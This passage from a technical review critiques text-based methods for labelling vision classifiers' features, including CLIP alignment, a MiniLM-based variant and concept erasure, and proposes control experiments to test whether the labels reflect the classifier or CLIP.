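This version of Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so CLIP still affects the result. But the final comparison uses the classifier's features, and the consistent gain suggests that the labels capture something those features represent. The labels could describe the individual photograph, or text-to-concept may only assign descriptions typical of the class, which may produce more typical pictures. A control using the labels of another photograph of the same class would separate the two explanations.

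### Labelling without CLIP

Sammani and colleagues object that text-to-concept interprets CLIP, and they built a method that replaces CLIP with MiniLM, a sentence encoder. MiniLM turns text into vectors so that texts with related meanings lie close together. It has no image encoder, so the method links text to images through the class names of the classifier being studied.

For a photograph with feature vector $f$, the classifier assigns a probability $o_k$ to each class $k$. The researchers embed "an image of a …" with each class name to get text vectors $u_k$. They then train a small nonlinear network that turns $f$ into a vector $\tilde f$ in the sentence encoder's space, using the loss

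$$-\sum_k o_k\,\log\frac{e^{\tilde f\cdot u_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde f\cdot u_j}} .$$

The loss is lowest when the similarities between $\tilde f$ and the class names match the classifier's probabilities, including how it splits probability between similar classes. The classifier and the sentence encoder stay fixed, and the photographs need no labels. Afterwards, any word can be compared with $\tilde f$. For their main experiments, Sammani and colleagues took the 20,000 most common English words and removed those too close to the class names.

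Across 40 classifiers, the method lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. A DINOv2 classifier's accuracy rose from 84.22% to 84.40%, but this DINOv2 had first been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. DINOv2 as released outputs no class probabilities, so the method would have nothing to match.

High accuracy shows that the method preserves the classifier's decisions. It doesn't show that the other words describe the classifier's features, and some algebra gives a reason for doubt. If the class vectors span the sentence encoder's space, one can write the vector $c$ of any other word as $\sum_k a_k u_k$, and then

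$$\tilde f\cdot c=\sum_k a_k\,(\tilde f\cdot u_k).$$

MiniLM's vectors ordinarily have 384 numbers, so the vectors for a thousand class names should be enough to span the space. The score for any word is then a weighted sum of the class scores, and the weights $a_k$ depend only on the sentence encoder. Two photographs with the same class scores therefore get the same score for every word, even if one shows stripes and the other doesn't.

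The class scores still contain more information than which class won. A horse under a striped blanket might slightly raise the score for "zebra", which would in turn raise the score for "striped". But the method can report a visual property only through its effect on the class scores, so its labels describe the classifier's output more than its features.

In an example from Sammani and colleagues, the highest-ranked concept for a photograph of a dumbbell was about lifting an arm to the side. They take this as a sign that the classifier associates dumbbells with arms, since most of its training photographs of dumbbells include an arm. But a sentence encoder would make the same association from text alone. Testing photographs of dumbbells on an empty floor could settle the question. If the arm concept scores just as high for those photographs, it comes from the word "dumbbell" and not from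 the images.

The dependence on class names also causes plain errors, as the paper's supplement acknowledges. Sammani and colleagues' method describes a classifier's recognition of a drake, the male duck, with the words "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the sentence encoder associates "drake" more strongly with the musician than with the bird. The African grey, a parrot, gets "Tanzania" and "purple". The researchers reply that such words make up only about 0.01% of the prediction score. But the vocabulary has nearly 20,000 words, so an equal share would be about 0.005% per word, and a small contribution does not show that a word is unimportant relative to the others. They also note that "duck" still appears among the top concepts for the drake, that a vocabulary designed for ImageNet reduces the problem, and that methods based on CLIP have it too.

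Sammani and colleagues compared their labels with CLIP's, but not with text-to-concept labels for the same classifiers. They measured how closely the concepts their method found in each image corresponded to those CLIP found with its own image encoder, using normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1. The score was 0.68 for DINOv2 and about 0.71 for another vision transformer. They don't report what score chance would produce, and in its standard form the measure doesn't require the names to agree. If one method assigned "lamp" to exactly the images that the other labelled "sea", the mismatch wouldn't lower the score. Both methods also recognise the class of the object, which could account for much of the score.

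Captions written by people are a more independent reference. Sammani and colleagues used their method to steer a language model that captions photographs from COCO, a collection that includes human captions. With DINOv2, the captions scored 17.3 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with the human captions, compared with 14.6 for ZeroCap, a similar method that uses CLIP. ZeroCap scored better on two other measures, which the researchers say is because those measures are sensitive to wording and style. Captions of this quality therefore don't need CLIP, but they too are evidence about the photographs rather than about which features DINOv2 uses to represent them.

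### Replacing CLIP with another image-text model

Fitting a second map from the same source model to a different image-text model, such as SigLIP, would test how much CLIP contributes to the labels. The labels should stay largely the same if they describe the source model, but change to match the new image-text model if they describe CLIP. If all the models share most of their concepts, the labels should agree for common objects and differ where the two image-text models have different concepts.

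The least-squares formula shows where to look. If $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are the scores that the two image-text models give a photograph for phrase $t$, the directions that their maps assign to the phrase differ by

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\,s_t-s'_t).$$

The labels can therefore change only where the source model's features predict the disagreement between CLIP and SigLIP. The informative photographs are those that the two models label differently with their own image encoders. Agreement on the rest is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since both models learned from captions and may make the same errors.

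Sammani and colleagues made a similar substitution when they tried four sentence encoders with a ResNet-50. Accuracy stayed between 75.73% and 75.80%, but they don't report comparing the labels. Accuracy depends on the class names, which the network learns to match whichever encoder it uses. How well an image matches any other word depends on where the encoder places that word relative to the class names, so labels drawn from those other words could change a good deal without affecting accuracy.

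### Using an untrained source model

An untrained copy of the source model has the same architecture but random weights, so it has learned no concepts. A map fitted to this copy should give poor labels if labels depend on learned features, but the labels would stay good if the map could supply CLIP's concepts by itself. Few people would defend such a strong form of the CLIP view. A more moderate version also predicts poor labels, because the map can only predict CLIP's scores from information in the features.

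The test is more useful as a baseline, both for particular words and for within-class fit. Random networks preserve some information about an image, so a label for a trained model is evidence of learning only if its accuracy exceeds the untrained copy's.

For components, the baseline could test whether people see themes too easily, since a reader may find one in almost any ten nouns. "Filing cabinet", "bathtub" and "bookstore", for example, suggest an indoor theme. People could judge the coherence of lists from trained and untrained components without knowing which is which. If they found both equally coherent, the apparent theme would be no evidence about DeiT.

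Sammani and colleagues fed random features into a network that they had already trained on DINOv2's real ones, and accuracy fell from 84.40% to 0.13%. This shows that the trained network uses its input. Finding out what a network would learn from random features requires training a new one on them.

### Planting a known feature

All the tests so far lack an independent record of what the source model represents. Training a source model on photographs in which a small coloured pattern in the corner reveals the right answer could provide one, because the model would almost certainly learn to detect the pattern. The candidate vocabulary would include a phrase for the pattern.

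If text labels describe the source model, the phrase should score highly whenever the pattern is present. If CLIP defines the labels, the phrase should score highly only to the extent that CLIP's own score for it responds to the pattern. If that score doesn't respond, the labels will omit the pattern. The view that the models share most of their concepts makes no clear prediction, because nothing in CLIP's training required it to learn an artificial pattern.

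To test for substitution, one would add the pattern only to the dog photographs in the set used to fit the map. If the pattern helps predict CLIP's score for "dog" beyond what the source model's other features predict, the map will give it some weight for that word. A photograph of a car with the pattern in its corner would then score higher for "dog" than the same photograph without it. The network that Athanasiadis and colleagues trained on revealing pixels for their stitching experiments could serve as the source model.

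Removing a feature takes less work than planting one. The source model could receive greyscale copies of the photographs while CLIP receives the colour originals. The source model could then only infer colour from the objects. A map fitted to these pairs might still give lemons the label "yellow", and its accuracy at naming colours would measure how well colours can be named by association alone. Recolouring a lemon blue at the same brightness would not change the greyscale copy, so the label would stay the same.

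### Removing the labelled direction

If a phrase names something the source model uses, removing its direction should change what the model can do. With $w=Wt$ for the phrase's direction and $\bar f$ for the average feature vector, the smallest change that gives every photograph the same aligned score is

$$f'=f-\frac{w\cdot(f-\bar f)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

A classifier that works on the source model's features then receives $f'$ instead of $f$. If "striped" describes a feature of the source model, whether or not CLIP shares the concept, the classifier should get worse at distinctions that depend on stripes. If the direction mostly reflects CLIP's association of stripes with zebras, the classifier should get worse at recognising zebras in general, including those whose stripes are hidden by mud. Removing random directions with the same variance would show how much damage any removal does,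 and removing a direction fitted to human annotations of stripes would show what effect to expect from removing the concept.

A null result would be hard to interpret because least squares can place $w$ along directions in which the features hardly vary. Removing $w$ would then change $f$ very little, even if the model represents stripes prominently in other directions. LEACE, one of the erasure methods that Canizales and colleagues use, is stricter because it prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

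The Waterbirds intervention is a test of this kind, but it removes whole components. Canizales and colleagues map the features into CLIP's space, remove individual concepts there, and map the result back. Their own erasure method makes the smallest change to the vector that sets the erased words' scores to zero and keeps the other words' scores the same. Every change therefore lies in the space spanned by the words' vectors, so with 300 words and a joint space of 512 dimensions, at least 212 dimensions never change.

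The finding that "harbour" alone could preserve the classification of some ships doesn't show that the word would be enough without the dimensions that the method left untouched. The classifier also received everything in those dimensions, which no word in the vocabulary describes. They were not enough by themselves, because the definition requires that no smaller set of words would preserve the classification.

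The researchers also checked whether a sufficient set of words stays sufficient when they restore up to ten other words at random. For a ResNet18's correct classifications of cars, the set stayed sufficient in 72% of cases, but for one type of error on satellite images, it did in only 53%. So restoring supposedly irrelevant words can change the prediction, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the words in the set.

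Odd explanations can appear even without an alignment map. When Canizales and colleagues applied their method to CLIP itself, which needs no such map, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for satellite pictures of crops. VGG19 had the lowest share of explanations rated plausible by a language model, and the researchers suspect the linear maps are the cause.

Sammani and colleagues also report interventions on word scores, though not on the source model's features. In a test with 140 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, their DINOv2 version classified 74 correctly, where guessing would give 70. Setting the scores of bird-related words to zero reduced this to 61, and shrinking all the other scores to a tenth raised it to 83. Because the method classifies from these word scores, the changes show that the words affect the rebuilt classifier, but not that DINOv2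 has the corresponding features.

Yamauchi and colleagues instead tested labels by altering the image. They used CLIPSeg, a segmentation model built on CLIP, to find the region each label refers to. They then gradually deleted that region from the photograph or inserted it into a blank image, and tracked the classifier's score for the predicted class. A good label should give a high average score during insertion and a low one during deletion.

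| Classifier | Insertion, random labels | Insertion, text-to-concept | Deletion, random labels | Deletion, text-to-concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.278 | 0.274 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Vision transformer | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| DINO transformer | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.319 | 0.328 |

Text-to-concept labels did about as well as random descriptions from the same list. The researchers' own method, which first isolates the features behind the prediction, did better in every case. For the DINO transformer, it scored 0.470 on insertion and 0.293 on deletion. So ordinary text-to-concept labels seem to describe what is in a photograph without identifying what the classifier relied on.

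However, CLIP helped choose both the labels and the regions used in this test, so an error in how it represents a word could affect both. Yamauchi and colleagues also point out that different descriptions can refer to nearly the same region. Deleting the region for "striped pattern" also removes most of the cat, so we can't tell from the fall in the classifier's score whether the stripes mattered.
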